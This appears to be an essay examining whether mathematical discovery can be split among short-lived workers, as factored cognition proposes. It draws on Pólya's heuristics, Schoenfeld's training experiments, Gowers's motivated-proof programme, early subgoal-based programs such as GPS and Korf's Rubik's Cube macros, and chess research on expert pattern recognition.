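Even if Poincaré was right about unconscious work, that work could still be divisible, because a mental process can have many parts that the person can't observe. Hadamard thought that many things happen in the unconscious at the same time. Poincaré's theory separates making combinations from choosing among them, and Hadamard quotes the poet Paul Valéry's remark that "it takes two to invent anything", one to make up combinations and the other to recognise the one that matters.

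The choosing is harder to divide. Poincaré thought that people feel the rules for it but can hardly state them, and he concluded that no machine could do mathematical work. The AI proofs of 2026 have refuted that conclusion, so a machine may still be able to follow rules that nobody can state. But workers who exchange only written messages can't send each other a feeling for elegance, so each worker who has to choose must already have it.

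Context-limited workers also cannot immerse themselves in a problem. They may have years of general training, as Poincaré did, but they cannot spend fifteen days on one question, as he did on this one. At an hour or two a day, that is 60 to 120 sessions of 15 minutes. Under Ought's rules, a different worker would take each session, and nearly all the notes each worker received would describe failed attempts.

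How much this matters depends on what Poincaré gained from the fifteen days. If he only picked out the relevant ideas, as in the comparison with hooked atoms, the workers lose little, because a list of ten ideas fits into a short message. But he may also have gained a sense of what an answer to this problem would look like. If so, a later worker could read the whole list and still not notice when two of the ideas fit together.

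## Can methods for finding proofs be written down and taught?

Workers with 15 minutes each can't develop a feeling for a problem as Poincaré did. They might manage without it if someone with long experience wrote down how to choose the next step. A tree of short-lived workers depends on such instructions, because the worker at the top has to pick good subproblems without knowing where they lead. *Recent Advances in Mathematics Education* (1982), a chapter in a teachers' monograph on problem solving, gives a reason to think such instructions are possible. AI researchers assume that experts behave consistently enough for a computer to simulate them, and if that is true, people should be able to follow the same detailed model.

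### Pólya's advice

The best-known attempt is *How to Solve It* (1945) by George Pólya, one of the mathematicians who answered Hadamard's inquiry. Pólya divides the work into four phases: understand the problem, devise a plan, carry it out, and look back at the solution. He offers heuristics for devising a plan, such as solving a related problem, working backwards from the conclusion, or trying to prove a stronger claim. A stronger claim is sometimes easier to prove because it gives the solver more to work with.

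Schoenfeld (1979), in *Explicit Heuristic Training as a Variable in Problem-Solving Performance*, set students a problem that shows how far this advice goes. For positive numbers p, q, r and s, prove that

(p² + 1)(q² + 1)(r² + 1)(s² + 1) / pqrs ≥ 16.

To understand the problem, a solver can try some numbers. When all four are 1, the left side is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16, so the two sides are equal. When all four are 2, the left side is about 39. Pólya's advice doesn't specify which numbers to try, and someone who tried only 2 would miss the important case.

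To form a plan, the solver can look for a related problem with fewer variables. This advice doesn't specify which variables to drop or how. One student set p = q and r = s, which reduces the number of variables, but couldn't make use of the result. It is more useful to notice that the left side is a product of four expressions of the form (x² + 1)/x, and to prove that each is at least 2.

The solver can also get there by strengthening the claim. The stronger claim is that for any number n of variables, the corresponding product is at least 2ⁿ, which suggests starting with n = 1. But the heuristic doesn't specify what to strengthen, and someone who tried to raise 16 to 17 would be trying to prove something false.

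The solver can then finish the one-variable problem by working backwards. Since x is positive, (x² + 1)/x ≥ 2 follows from x² + 1 ≥ 2x, which follows from x² − 2x + 1 ≥ 0. The solver still has to recognise the left side as (x − 1)², which is never negative. To carry out the plan, the solver multiplies four such inequalities together. Looking back, the solver can see that equality holds only when every variable is 1.

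Another of Schoenfeld's problems calls for the same heuristic, used differently. The student has to prove that (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c)(1 − d) ≥ 1 − a − b − c − d for a, b, c and d between 0 and 1. The one-variable version is useless here because it is just 1 − a ≥ 1 − a. The two-variable version works, since (1 − a)(1 − b) = 1 − a − b + ab, and the solver can then bring in c and d one at a time.

### Seven students and five strategies

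Schoenfeld wanted to know whether explicit teaching of heuristics makes a difference. He recruited seven science and mathematics undergraduates at Berkeley and chose four at random to learn five strategies:

- draw a diagram
- look for a pattern or an inductive argument when the problem contains a whole number n
- argue by contradiction or contrapositive
- try a similar problem with fewer variables
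- establish subgoals

All seven students took a five-problem test, thinking aloud, with 20 minutes per problem. Over two weeks they worked on the same 20 practice problems and saw the same solutions, then took a second test. The four trained students also had the list in front of them and notes showing where each solution used a strategy. They practised one strategy per session, while the other three worked through the problems in a scrambled order. Every five minutes during the second test, Schoenfeld told all the students to stop and reconsider, and the trained students to look at the list as well.

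Three of the trained students solved two more problems on the second test than on the first, and the fourth solved three more. The untrained students' scores changed by +1, 0 and −1. If training had no effect, the chance that all four trained students would improve more than all three untrained students is 1 in 35. But two of the trained students solved nothing on the first test and two problems on the second, which only matched the final scores of two untrained students.

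The transcripts are stronger evidence than the scores. Three of the four trained students proved the inequality with p, q, r and s, and none of the untrained students did, though one came close. One trained student went down the list: he couldn't see a diagram to draw, the problem had no whole number n, and the contrapositive made no sense, so he tried fewer variables and solved the problem within five minutes. A worker with no special feeling for inequalities could follow that procedure.

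All four trained students solved a problem about counting the subsets of a set with n elements, and none of the untrained students did. The untrained students had seen four problems solved by looking at small values of n, and could later quote some of the practice problems almost word for word, but none of them tried small values on the test. Solved problems alone were not enough for them to learn the method, which the trained students learned when it was explicitly labeled.

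The least successful strategy on the list was the one closest to factored cognition, in which students considered whether they could "decompose the problem so that a number of easier results can be combined". Schoenfeld found no clear benefit from teaching this and blamed the teaching. He concluded that "subgoals" is only a convenient label for a class of different skills, and that it had been naive to expect students to learn them from five practice problems.

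### One name for many strategies

Schoenfeld argues in *Learning to think mathematically*, a 1992 review, that Pólya's descriptions of other heuristics are also only labels. They let people recognise a strategy when they see it but aren't detailed enough for a newcomer to carry it out. For example, the advice to examine special cases means something different in each of his three example problems.

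The first problem is to find a formula for the sum of k/(k + 1)! from k = 1 to n. Trying n = 1, 2 and 3 gives 1/2, 5/6 and 23/24, which suggests 1 − 1/(n + 1)!. The second is to find how the roots of a polynomial change when one reverses the order of its coefficients. Small values of n can mislead the solver here, and it helps more to try polynomials that factor easily. For example, (2x + 1)(x + 4)(3x − 2) has roots −1/2, −4 and 2/3, and the reversed polynomial has roots −2, −1/4 and 3/2, so each root becomes its reciprocal. In the third problem, each term of a sequence is the average of the previous two. Starting with 0 and 1 gives the sequence 0, 1, 1/2, 3/4, 5/8 and so on. It approaches 2/3, which suggests the general rule.

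Schoenfeld thinks one could find a dozen more strategies under the same name, and that nearly all of Pólya's heuristics split into narrower strategies like this. He also reports evidence from the 1980s that students can learn the narrower strategies. This is encouraging for factored cognition, because a tree of workers can hold a much longer list of instructions than any student would memorise.

A long list brings back the problem of choosing from it. Suppose ten heuristics each split into twelve strategies, for a total of 120. Ought's worker can delegate at most 100 tasks, but with one more level of delegation the tree could try every strategy on a problem that needs only one. If a proof needs five such choices in a row, and nobody can tell which choices are good until the end, there are 120⁵ combinations, or about 25 billion.

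The evidence that training carries over to unfamiliar problems is weak. Schoenfeld's second test used the same five classes of problem as the practice sessions. Among the earlier studies he reviews, Wilson (1967) and Smith (1973) found that the general heuristics they taught did not transfer to new domains. Others found only a correlation between using heuristics and doing somewhat better on tests. E. G. Begle's 1979 survey of research on mathematics education concluded that strategies depend so often on the problem and the student that hoping to find a few to teach everyone is "far too simplistic". Allen Newell, a pioneer of AI, summed up his field's response as "Polya revered and Polya ignored", because researchers admired Pólya's ideas but found them too informal to program.

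Students may also fail to use a strategy they know. One trained student began the inequality with messy algebra and looked at the list only when the five-minute warning came, after which she soon solved it. Two untrained students, who didn't have the list, carried on with their algebra through three warnings. Schoenfeld describes this as a general pattern in a retrospective on his 1985 book *Mathematical Problem Solving*. Effective solvers monitor their progress and change direction when necessary, while unsuccessful ones tend to pick an approach quickly and stick with it.

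A divided system could be better than a student at this, because one worker can interrupt another. Schoenfeld's warning was the same every five minutes and took no mathematical skill to deliver. But a worker needs skill to decide whether a half-finished calculation is worth continuing, and the worker who has to decide hasn't spent any time on the calculation.

### Gowers's programme

Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician and Fields medallist, wants to make the instructions for finding proofs precise enough for a computer. In *How do human mathematicians avoid big searches?* (2017), he described his approach as in Pólya's spirit, but aimed at educating computers rather than people. He started a research group to pursue it in April 2022.

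In *Announcing an automatic theorem proving project*, Gowers asks how mathematicians regularly find long and complicated proofs, even though the general problem of finding them is intractable if P ≠ NP. His broad answer is that mathematicians consider only a tiny fraction of all statements, and that the proofs they find have much more structure than the formal definition of a proof requires. He wants to know what this structure is, and how people prune the search tree so well that they rarely have to backtrack. He therefore discourages writing programs that make searches a mathematician wouldn't make, even when a computer could easily finish them.

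Gowers is looking for motivated proofs, an idea that *Data for Mathematical Copilots* (2024) traces to Pólya in 1949. *Towards a database of motivated proofs* (Gowers, 2026) defines a motivated proof as one presented in a way that makes clear where its ideas come from. The opposite is a proof with a "rabbit out of a hat", such as a formula that is introduced without explanation and later turns out to be exactly right.

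Even a routine textbook proof can contain a small rabbit. A set is closed if every point outside it is the centre of some ball that misses the set entirely. To prove that the union of two closed sets A and B is closed, a textbook might begin by taking δ to be the smaller of two numbers α and β, before the reader knows why. Gowers (2022), in *Outline of a proof-finding algorithm*, reaches δ without foresight:

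1. Take any point x outside the union. The goal is to find a radius δ such that the ball around x misses both sets.
2. Since x is outside A and A is closed, some ball of radius α around x misses A. In the same way, some ball of radius β misses B.
3. Nothing yet suggests a value for δ, so leave it as a placeholder and carry on as if someone had chosen it.
4. Work backwards. Any point within δ of x must also be within α and within β, so it is enough that δ ≤ α and δ ≤ β.
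5. Look for a positive number that satisfies both conditions. The smaller of α and β does.

Gowers lists nine types of move that cover proofs like this one, in a rough order of priority. The program tidies up the statement whenever it can, then draws simple conclusions from what it already has. It unfolds definitions only when these moves run out, and introduces a placeholder when the proof requires an object that isn't available yet. An earlier program by Ganesalingam and Gowers (2013) used a similar list and always made the highest-priority move available. On many routine problems, this requires no backtracking.

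This is very close to what factored cognition requires. Each move depends only on the current state of the problem, which here is a few lines long, so a different worker could make each move. The placeholder also solves a problem with the midpoint search, in which workers had to guess an intermediate state before they could ask about it. With a placeholder, they write down the conditions the missing object must satisfy and choose the object last.

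### Where the rules run out

Choosing which known theorem to use is harder. Gowers (2022), in *What library reasoning is acceptable in a motivated proof?*, considers a solver who wants one object x that meets infinitely many conditions at once, where each condition is easy to meet separately. The Baire category theorem can supply such an x if each condition holds for "almost all" x in a certain technical sense. An experienced mathematician might think of this theorem because few tools produce an object that meets all the conditions together, and most of them need some notion of "almost all". Gowers suggests storing this know-how in the program's library next to the ordinary theorems.

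Gowers raises the worry that one could cheat by adding a new principle whenever a step seemed unmotivated. He isn't too concerned, because he thinks a student who asked how anyone came up with the theorem would find the explanation convincing. That is a fair defence of this principle as teaching, but it doesn't settle how many such principles research mathematics needs. Schoenfeld's dozen versions of "special cases" suggest that the number is large. Gowers also says he has no complete criterion for when using a known theorem counts as motivated.

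Some problems also seem to need an idea that is in no library. Asvin G., in *On the Mechanical Creation of Mathematical Concepts*, uses the puzzle of whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left when two diagonally opposite corners are removed from a chessboard. When every attempt fails, a mathematician looks for an invariant, a quantity that explains the failures. Here the explanation comes from the board's colouring. Each domino covers one square of each colour, but the removed corners have the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Asvin G. argues that the general heuristic of looking for an invariant guides the solver towards the colouring but doesn't determine it, because the solver has to discover that idea from this particular problem.

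Gowers's placeholder narrows the gap considerably. Suppose the solver decides to give each square a number, without choosing the numbers yet, and requires the two squares under any domino to add up to zero. Neighbouring squares must then have opposite numbers, so putting +1 in one corner forces +1 and −1 to alternate across the board, which is the usual colouring. The full board adds up to zero, but removing two corners with the same sign leaves a total of 2 or −2, so dominoes can't cover the remaining squares. The solver now only has to think of numbering the squares so that every domino adds up to zero. This is a much smaller idea than the colouring, and a library could plausibly contain it as a general way to look for invariants.

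### What the programme has produced

One result is a tool for generalising proofs, which automates part of one of Pólya's heuristics. *Automatically Generalizing Proofs and Statements* (Gandhi, Tadipatri and Gowers, 2025) describes a program in Lean that takes a proof that √17 is irrational and identifies the only fact about 17 that the proof uses, which is that 17 is prime. It then outputs a proof that √p is irrational for any prime p. Given a proof that √17 + 17 is irrational, it distinguishes the two 17s, which play different roles, and proves that √p + n is irrational for any prime p and any whole number n. The tool needs a finished proof as input, so it can help a solver learn from one success but cannot find the first proof.

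The larger project is a database. In *Creating a database of motivated proofs* (2025), Gowers set a target of about 1,000 proofs within two years. Contributors will build each proof on a platform where they can select expressions, click buttons and choose from short menus, but cannot type in ideas. To use a clever formula, they have to generate it from what is already on the screen. By March 2026 the group had a working prototype, which Gowers called very preliminary.

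The platform's rule for recalling theorems shows how much expertise the small moves still need. As a rule of thumb, a theorem counts as obvious if it is one of the first that ChatGPT suggests in response to a prompt that doesn't reveal the answer. Gowers told ChatGPT that he had a function f on the real numbers and wanted some z with f(z) = 1, and its second suggestion was the theorem he needed, the intermediate value theorem. The move is short and any worker could request it, but choosing the theorem depends on a model trained on a vast amount of mathematics, and nobody has written down rules for making that choice.

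Progress in AI has made Gowers more cautious about the case for the programme. In the abstract of his Isaac Newton Institute talk *What role is there, if any, for human-oriented automatic theorem proving today?*, he argues "more tentatively" than at an earlier meeting that it is still worth studying how people find proofs. He also hoped that the database would help AI systems. In September 2025 he expected that models trained on ordinary papers, which hide how their authors found the ideas, would mostly guess and check and struggle with research problems. The AI proofs of 2026 have made that forecast out of date. In May 2026 Gowers said he had revised his view of language models upward by a fairly large amount, and in August he analysed what kinds of mathematics they do well. The success of these systems doesn't settle whether people's discoveries break down into small justified moves.

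### Explaining a step and choosing it

If Gowers is right, this is the strongest case that the work of finding proofs can be divided. Each move would come with a reason short enough to fit in a message, and the workers wouldn't all need to have spent a long time immersed in the problem.

The main difficulty is hindsight. Someone who already knows a proof can often give a good reason for each step, but there may have been equally good reasons for other steps that lead nowhere. Gowers recognises this problem, and counts a proof as unmotivated if it makes a series of simple deductions with no obvious purpose until they suddenly prove useful, because the solver had no clear reason to choose those deductions over many others. He also accepts that motivating every move in advance may be unrealistic, and would allow a small search if the solver can soon tell that a branch is good.

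The amount of work depends on how soon a wrong choice becomes apparent. Suppose a proof takes 50 moves and each one has three well-motivated alternatives. If a wrong choice shows up after one further move, workers need to try only a few hundred moves in total. If it shows up only at the end, there are 3⁵⁰ possible routes, or about 7 × 10²³.

Gowers has proposed a rule that would help measure this. When several theorems in the library fit a request, the program would number them at random and hide their statements, so that a contributor couldn't use private knowledge to pick the right one. The contributor would have to try them, as a worker who had never seen the proof would.

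## What happened when early programs divided problems into subgoals?

Allen Newell, who said that AI researchers had revered Pólya and ignored him, had been Pólya's student. Laird and Rosenbloom (1992), in *The Research of Allen Newell*, mention that Newell took Pólya's class on mathematical methods while studying physics. In the 1950s, Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw wrote two programs in which they turned one of Pólya's heuristics, working backwards from the conclusion, into exact instructions.

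### The Logic Theorist

*The Logic Theory Machine* (Newell and Simon, 1956) described the earlier program, which became known as the Logic Theorist. Its task was to prove theorems of propositional logic from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. The program started with five axioms and could also use theorems it had already proved.

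The program searched for an axiom or earlier theorem that would give the new theorem in a single step. If it found none, it searched for one that would reduce the problem to proving something else. For example, if it had to prove B and already had "A implies B" as an axiom or theorem, A became a subproblem. To prove that p implies p, it could start from the known statement that p implies "p or p". It then only had to show that "p or p" implies p, which is an axiom.

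The program made a quick attempt at each new subproblem and, if that failed, put it at the end of a list to try later. Each item on the list is close to a context-limited subtask, because whoever works on it needs the short statement and the stored theorems but doesn't need to know what the result is for.

The Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the book's second chapter. Newell, Shaw and Simon compared it with what they called the British Museum algorithm, which lists everything provable in one step, then in two steps, and so on until the theorem appears. They estimated that the algorithm would take hundreds of thousands of years to reach the first sixty or so theorems in the chapter.

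This made the Logic Theorist look better than it was, because far more efficient exhaustive methods existed. Soon afterwards the logician Hao Wang wrote a program that proved more than 200 of the book's propositional theorems in about three minutes of computing. Wang's program also worked backwards, but only by taking apart the statement it was given, as in a cut-free proof. Unlike the Logic Theorist, it was certain to find a proof of any provable statement in propositional logic. But it couldn't use earlier results, so it would have struggled with theorems whose only short proofs use a lemma.

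The Logic Theorist could use lemmas, but its success depended heavily on the order in which it received them. It was given theorems in Whitehead and Russell's order, which they had arranged so that later theorems followed from earlier ones. Its designers also tried rules for managing subproblems, such as attempting simpler-looking ones first and discarding ones that were probably false. Some of these rules changed which theorems it could prove, but none made it much more efficient overall.

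### Means-ends analysis

Two years later, Newell and Simon (1958), in *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program*, turned to a program that could work on many kinds of problem. They and Shaw presented it in 1959 as the General Problem Solver, or GPS. It chooses subgoals by means-ends analysis:

1. Compare the current state with the goal, and stop if they are the same.
2. Pick the most important difference, using a fixed ranking.
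3. Look up this difference in a table that lists the operators, or permitted moves, that reduce it.
4. If an operator can be used on the current state, apply it and return to step 1.
5. If it can't, make its preconditions a new subgoal and run the whole procedure on that.
6. If the new subgoal looks no easier than the one it came from, drop it and try another operator.

Newell and Simon's everyday example was a parent taking a child to nursery school. The difference between the current situation and the goal is distance, which a car reduces. The car won't start without a working battery, so getting a battery becomes a subgoal.

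In one logic exercise, GPS has to turn "R and (not-P implies Q)" into "(Q or P) and R". It first detects that R is on the wrong side of "and". The table lists a rule that swaps the two sides, and applying it gives "(not-P implies Q) and R".

Now the left-hand part has "implies" where the goal has "or". GPS first tries a rule that converts between "A or B" and "not (not-A and not-B)". This rule doesn't apply to an expression with "implies", so GPS considers the subgoal of making it apply. That would require removing the same "implies", so GPS rejects the subgoal as no easier than the original one. It then tries a rule that turns "A implies B" into "not-A or B". Here A is not-P, and not-not-P is P, so the result is "(P or Q) and R".

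The only remaining difference is the order of P and Q. GPS swaps them and reaches the goal. The trace in *General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)* lists 16 numbered goals and subgoals for this three-step derivation.

A context-limited worker could make any of these choices, because each needs only two short expressions and the table. But people had written the table. They had decided that the position of a term and the type of connective were differences worth noticing, and had chosen which to deal with first.

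### How much work good subgoals save

Suppose that there are b possible moves at every step and that the solution takes d moves. An unguided search may have to try b^d sequences. If someone supplies subgoals that divide the solution into k equal stretches, each stretch needs at most b^(d/k) trials. The program can search the stretches one after another, so their costs add up instead of multiplying, and the total falls from

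b^d to about k · b^(d/k).

With b = 10, d = 12 and k = 3, this is 3 × 10⁴, or 30,000 trials, instead of a trillion.

A program that uses subgoals can choose the wrong ones many times and still do less work than an unguided search. If testing a set of subgoals takes 30,000 trials, the program could test about 33 million wrong sets before it had done as much work as the unguided search.

Picking subgoals blindly is still worse than not using them. In this example, the program needs two intermediate states, one after four moves and one after eight. There can be 100 million such pairs, and testing them all would take three trillion trials. As in the midpoint model, a rough guide that narrows the list is enough to make subgoals worthwhile.

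Herbert Gelernter's geometry program, written at IBM in the late 1950s, worked backwards from the theorem and used a diagram as a guide of this kind. If a subgoal was to prove that two angles were equal, the program could measure them in the diagram and drop the subgoal if they clearly weren't. This pruned the search very effectively. Mathematicians do something similar when they test a proposed lemma on small numbers. The test removes false lemmas, but it doesn't remove true lemmas that are no use in the proof.

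Dividing a problem also makes it easier to learn from success. Around the same time, R. M. Friedberg, also at IBM, tried to make a machine learn to write 64-instruction programs for very simple tasks, such as combining two bits. Whenever a program worked, the machine became more likely to reuse each of that program's instructions. Learning this way took about a thousand times as long as trying programs at random, because a single instruction is rarely good or bad by itself. Friedberg and his colleagues had more success when they broke a problem into parts for the machine to solve in order.

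### Subgoals that undo one another

The formula assumes that reaching one subgoal doesn't undo another. In *Using Goal Structure to Direct Search in a Problem Solver*, Tate (1975) studied what he called interaction problems, in which plans for separate goals interfere when combined. A typical example is swapping the values of two registers (small storage locations in a computer).

Suppose register X holds 3 and register Y holds 8. One worker has to put 8 into X, so they copy Y into X. Another has to put 3 into Y, so they copy X into Y. Either plan works alone, but if the first worker goes first, both registers end up holding 8 and the 3 is lost. The workers could avoid this by first saving the 3 in a third register, but neither worker's goal involves one.

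The best-known case is the Sussman anomaly, named after Gerald Sussman, who wrote a block-stacking program called HACKER in the early 1970s. Block C is on block A, and block B is next to them on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. If the program tries to put A on B first, it moves C aside and puts A on B, but then has to take A off to put B on C. If it puts B on C first, A is at the bottom of the pile, and the program has to dismantle the pile to get it out. HACKER initially treated the two subgoals as independent and then used debugging routines to repair the conflict.

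Korf (1985) argued in *Macro-Operators* that this conflict comes from the choice of subgoals, not from the blocks. If someone adds the subgoal that the bottom block is on the table, GPS can build the tower from the bottom up without undoing anything. A person has to supply that subgoal, even though it is obvious to anyone who has stacked blocks.

Conflicts between subgoals are much harder to fix in Rubik's Cube. A set of subgoals is serialisable if one can reach them in some order without undoing an earlier one. The natural subgoals for the cube are to put each small piece, or cubie, in its place. They aren't serialisable, because every published solution moves cubies that are already in place in order to position the rest.

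Korf looked for some other sign of progress. He used a 2 × 2 × 2 version of the cube, whose 3,674,160 states are few enough for a computer to work out how far each one is from the solution. The farthest states are 11 moves away and the average is 8.76. He tested four plausible measures of progress, including the number of cubies in the right place. For almost every score on every measure, the states with that score were within 10% of the average distance. The states that looked closest to the solution were farther away than average.

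One set of subgoals always works, which is to get one move closer to the solution each time. But Korf knew no way to recognise such a move without an exhaustive search or a table of every state. The bit-by-bit method of writing out a proof has the same defect, since it divides the task perfectly into questions that are too hard to answer. In an earlier paper, *A Program That Learns to Solve Rubik's Cube* (1982), Korf also pointed out that nobody knew of a set of strictly sequential subgoals for NP-hard problems, which are at least as hard as every problem in NP.

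### Macros for Rubik's Cube

Korf partly solved this problem by using larger steps. A macro-operator, or macro, is a sequence of moves that the solver treats as one. Each macro in his system puts one more cubie in place. It may disturb the cubies already in place, but it restores them by the end.

To solve the cube, the program finds the next cubie, looks up the macro for its current position, and applies it, without any search. Korf's table for the full 3 × 3 × 3 cube has only 238 macros of up to 16 moves each, although the cube has about 4 × 10¹⁹ states. Each stage needs entries only for the places where the next cubie could be, so the number of entries is the sum of the possibilities at each stage, while the number of states is roughly their product. The solutions averaged about 90 moves, which is fewer than most people used, although every state can be solved in 20 or fewer.

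The program also found the macros itself, in about 15 minutes on a computer of the time. It started from the solved cube and tried sequences of moves. If two sequences take a cubie to the same place and orientation, doing the first and then the second in reverse returns that cubie to its starting position, though other cubies may have moved. The program could therefore find long macros by searching for sequences only half as long, and it made the longest ones by joining shorter macros.

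This is the most encouraging of these early results for factored cognition. A worker who applies a macro needs to know only where one cubie is, not why the macro works. The slow search for macros happens once, and every later puzzle requires only look-ups. According to Korf, that search takes about as long as solving a single scrambled puzzle without macros.

But Korf chose placing cubies as the subgoals, and the program only had a rule for choosing which cubie to place next. The method also depends on a property Korf called operator decomposability, which means that one can work out what a move does to each cubie without looking at the others. This lets a macro that works for one arrangement work for a vast number of others. A step in a proof need not have this property, because whether it helps can depend on the rest of the argument.

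Later programs needed less help from people. Guvenir and Ernst (1990) used macros in a program that learns the heuristic information GPS needs. Katz and Tahir's *Towards Automated Discovery of God-Like Folk Algorithms for Rubik's Cube* describes a program that constructs macro tables automatically, favouring tables with few rules that give short solutions. These puzzles are unusually convenient, though, because their designers can list every piece and every legal move in advance. In the puzzle of covering a chessboard with dominoes, the solution depends on the colours of the squares, which someone describing the positions of the dominoes might never mention.

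### Ought's reason for hope

Ought recognised the resemblance to this work, saying in its 2018 talk that it was "essentially trying to succeed where GOFAI failed". GOFAI, or "good old-fashioned AI", is a nickname for programs like GPS that reason with explicit symbols and rules. Ought thought its main advantage was that it could accept exponentially large computations, because it planned to approximate them through distillation instead of running them directly.

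One of Ought's examples is working out a sentence's meaning from the meanings of all possible pairs of its phrases. Ought acknowledged that this would take far too much computation, and that finding the right decomposition is much harder than understanding the sentence. But if a model can learn to skip most of the work, which a designer of GPS could not have relied on, a decomposition only has to give the right answer in principle.

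Korf's Rubik's Cube program is a small precedent, since one search produced a table that made later searches unnecessary. But his computer could finish that search in 15 minutes, whereas Ought's larger trees are too big to run even once. Automating most of the steps wouldn't change that. If a task takes a trillion steps and a model handles 90% of them, people still have to do 100 billion. Ought said a model would have to replace entire branches of the tree, and learn to do so without an exponential amount of training data.

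This hope bears more directly on how much computation the search takes than on how to choose subgoals. GPS had no useful subgoals for Rubik's Cube, and a fast approximation of GPS wouldn't have had them either. An exhaustive search could find good subgoals, as Korf's program found macros, but a model would have to learn the result without anyone running the search.

Ought's tree has one advantage over GPS that doesn't depend on distillation. GPS could use only what was in its table, but each worker in the tree is a person, or a model trained to imitate one, and almost anyone would know to begin a tower with the bottom block. So a tree may succeed on many problems where GPS failed, without any worker needing more than 15 minutes. But in research mathematics, where to begin may be obvious only to someone who has worked in the field for years.

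## Is expert intuition a store of patterns, and can the store be divided?

Most of what psychologists know about how experts see where to begin comes from chess. In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot compared masters with weaker players choosing a move. He found no large difference in how they searched. Masters considered about as many moves as weaker players, perhaps fewer, but they considered good ones, while weaker players spent much of their time analysing bad ones. De Groot said that after five seconds the world champion Max Euwe understood a position better than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes.

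A session in Ought's framework also lasts fifteen minutes, so a strong amateur in one of Ought's workspaces would finish knowing less about the position than Euwe did almost immediately.

### Five seconds at the board

De Groot also showed players a position for about five seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. Grandmasters and masters typically placed 23 or 24 pieces out of 25 correctly. They lost this advantage when the pieces stood on random squares, which suggests that their memories were not unusually good in general.

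Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the experiment with a master, a Class A player (a good club player) and a beginner. The master complained that some positions came from the middle of an exchange of pieces and made no sense to him. All three did better on a second set of positions without this problem.

| Player | Real positions with 24–26 pieces | Second set of real positions | Random positions |
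|---|---|---|---|
| Master | about 16 pieces | 81% | about 2 pieces |
| Class A | about 8 pieces | 49% | about 2.5 pieces |
| Beginner | about 4 pieces | 33% | about 3 pieces |

People can hold only a few items in short-term memory. Chase and Simon reasoned that if a master has room for about five items but remembers more than 20 pieces, each item must stand for four or five pieces. They called these items chunks.

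To find out where one chunk ends and the next begins, Chase and Simon filmed the players copying a position that they could look back at whenever they liked. They assumed that a player takes in one chunk per glance. Players rarely paused for more than two seconds between pieces they placed after the same glance. These pieces also tended to be related by standing next to each other, defending each other or having the same colour. When a player had looked back between placing two pieces, the two were related only about as often as a random pair. Pauses longer than two seconds divided the pieces in much the same way when players worked from memory, so Chase and Simon treated such a pause as the edge of a chunk. More than three quarters of the master's chunks were of three familiar kinds, such as chains of pawns or a castled king with the pieces around it.

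One prediction was that the master would remember larger chunks than the other players but about the same number of them. His first chunk was larger, averaging 3.8 pieces to the beginner's 2.4, but contrary to the prediction he also remembered more chunks, 7.7 to the beginner's 5.3. Chase and Simon suspected that masters organise chunks into larger structures.

### Templates and the size of the store

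Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of random and distorted chess positions*, suggest that this might be a template, a large chunk with a fixed core of about a dozen pieces, typical of a familiar opening, and slots that the player can quickly fill with the details of a particular game. In their experiment, the largest chunk that masters put back on the board averaged about ten pieces. They estimate that learning one template may take hours and that a master has several thousand.

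The result on random boards also needed correcting. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, reviewed 13 experiments and found that the strongest group remembered more than the weakest in all but Chase and Simon's. The advantage is small, about one extra piece for every 400 Elo rating points (a lead that means scoring about ten points in eleven games), compared with about five on real positions. A small advantage fits the theory, because someone who knows more patterns will more often recognize one that has arisen by chance.

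Simon and Kevin Gilmartin estimated in 1973 that a master knows about 50,000 chunks, roughly the number of words an educated person knows. According to Gobet's *Chunks*, they reached this figure through computer simulation and mathematical extrapolation. The psychologist Dennis Holding objected that the number would halve if one chunk could serve for both White and Black, and would be smaller still if players recognised the same pattern anywhere on the board.

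Gobet and Simon tested this by showing 25 players mirror images of real positions. Swapping left and right reduced masters' recall from 77% to 63%, so players seem to store patterns together with their location. But swapping the two colours did not reliably change the players' recall, so Holding could still be right about the first halving. In the accompanying simulation, recall rose only with the logarithm of the number of patterns, so it gives only a rough estimate of that number, and the figure of 50,000 is best read as "tens of thousands".

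### Intuition as recognition

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, in a passage on Quotewise, quotes Simon's conclusion that intuition "is nothing more and nothing less than recognition". In Simon's theory, years of practice link each pattern to a move worth considering, so a player who once worked the move out slowly now remembers it on seeing the pattern.

In *Expertise and Intuition*, Gobet and Chassy collect evidence that strong players depend heavily on such quick recognition. A grandmaster solved nearly half of a set of chess problems within ten seconds, while a weak club player solved fewer than 5%. Ratings in speed chess, where players have about five seconds per move, share 81% of their variance with ratings in ordinary chess, where they have about three minutes. *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search* reports that a top grandmaster played only slightly below his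 usual level against half a dozen grandmaster-strength opponents at once.

The speed-chess figure is weaker evidence than it looks. It shows that mostly the same people are good at both forms of the game, which would also be true if strong players simply calculated faster. Gobet and Chassy themselves say that people play worse with less time to think, though grandmasters still play fairly well.

Simon's theory also has a gap that matters for divided work. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus pointed out that a position contains several chunks, each of which may suggest a different move, and that the theory does not explain how the player chooses among them. De Groot objected that intuition combines old elements into new solutions as well as repeating old ones. If they are right, even a complete list of a master's patterns would not fully explain the master's intuition.

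### From chess to mathematics

The evidence that this carries over to mathematics is indirect. Gobet and Simon list studies that found the same interaction between skill and meaningful material in Go, bridge, Othello, electronics, computer programming and basketball, but none in mathematics. Physics is probably the closest field with direct evidence about solving problems. Gobet and Chassy cite work in which physics experts solved routine problems in seconds. With experience, people switched from working backwards from the question to working forwards from the facts they had. A tree of workers, like the Logic Theorist, usually has to work backwards, as the physics novices did.

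Routine problems are the easiest to explain by recognition, though. Gobet and Chassy use "intuition" for an expert's rapid understanding of a problem and "insight" for a sudden solution after a long and unsuccessful search. Ramanujan's answer at the stove was intuition in this sense. Recognition explains it well, because he had worked with continued fractions for years. Poincaré's idea on the omnibus was insight, and experiments on incubation are more relevant to it than experiments on chess memory.

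### Harth's primitives

Rohin Shah's objection to factored cognition is about rapid intuition. In the version Rafael Harth quotes, Shah says the way Ramanujan found his continued fraction "does not sound very decomposable" and seems to need "magic flashes of intuition".

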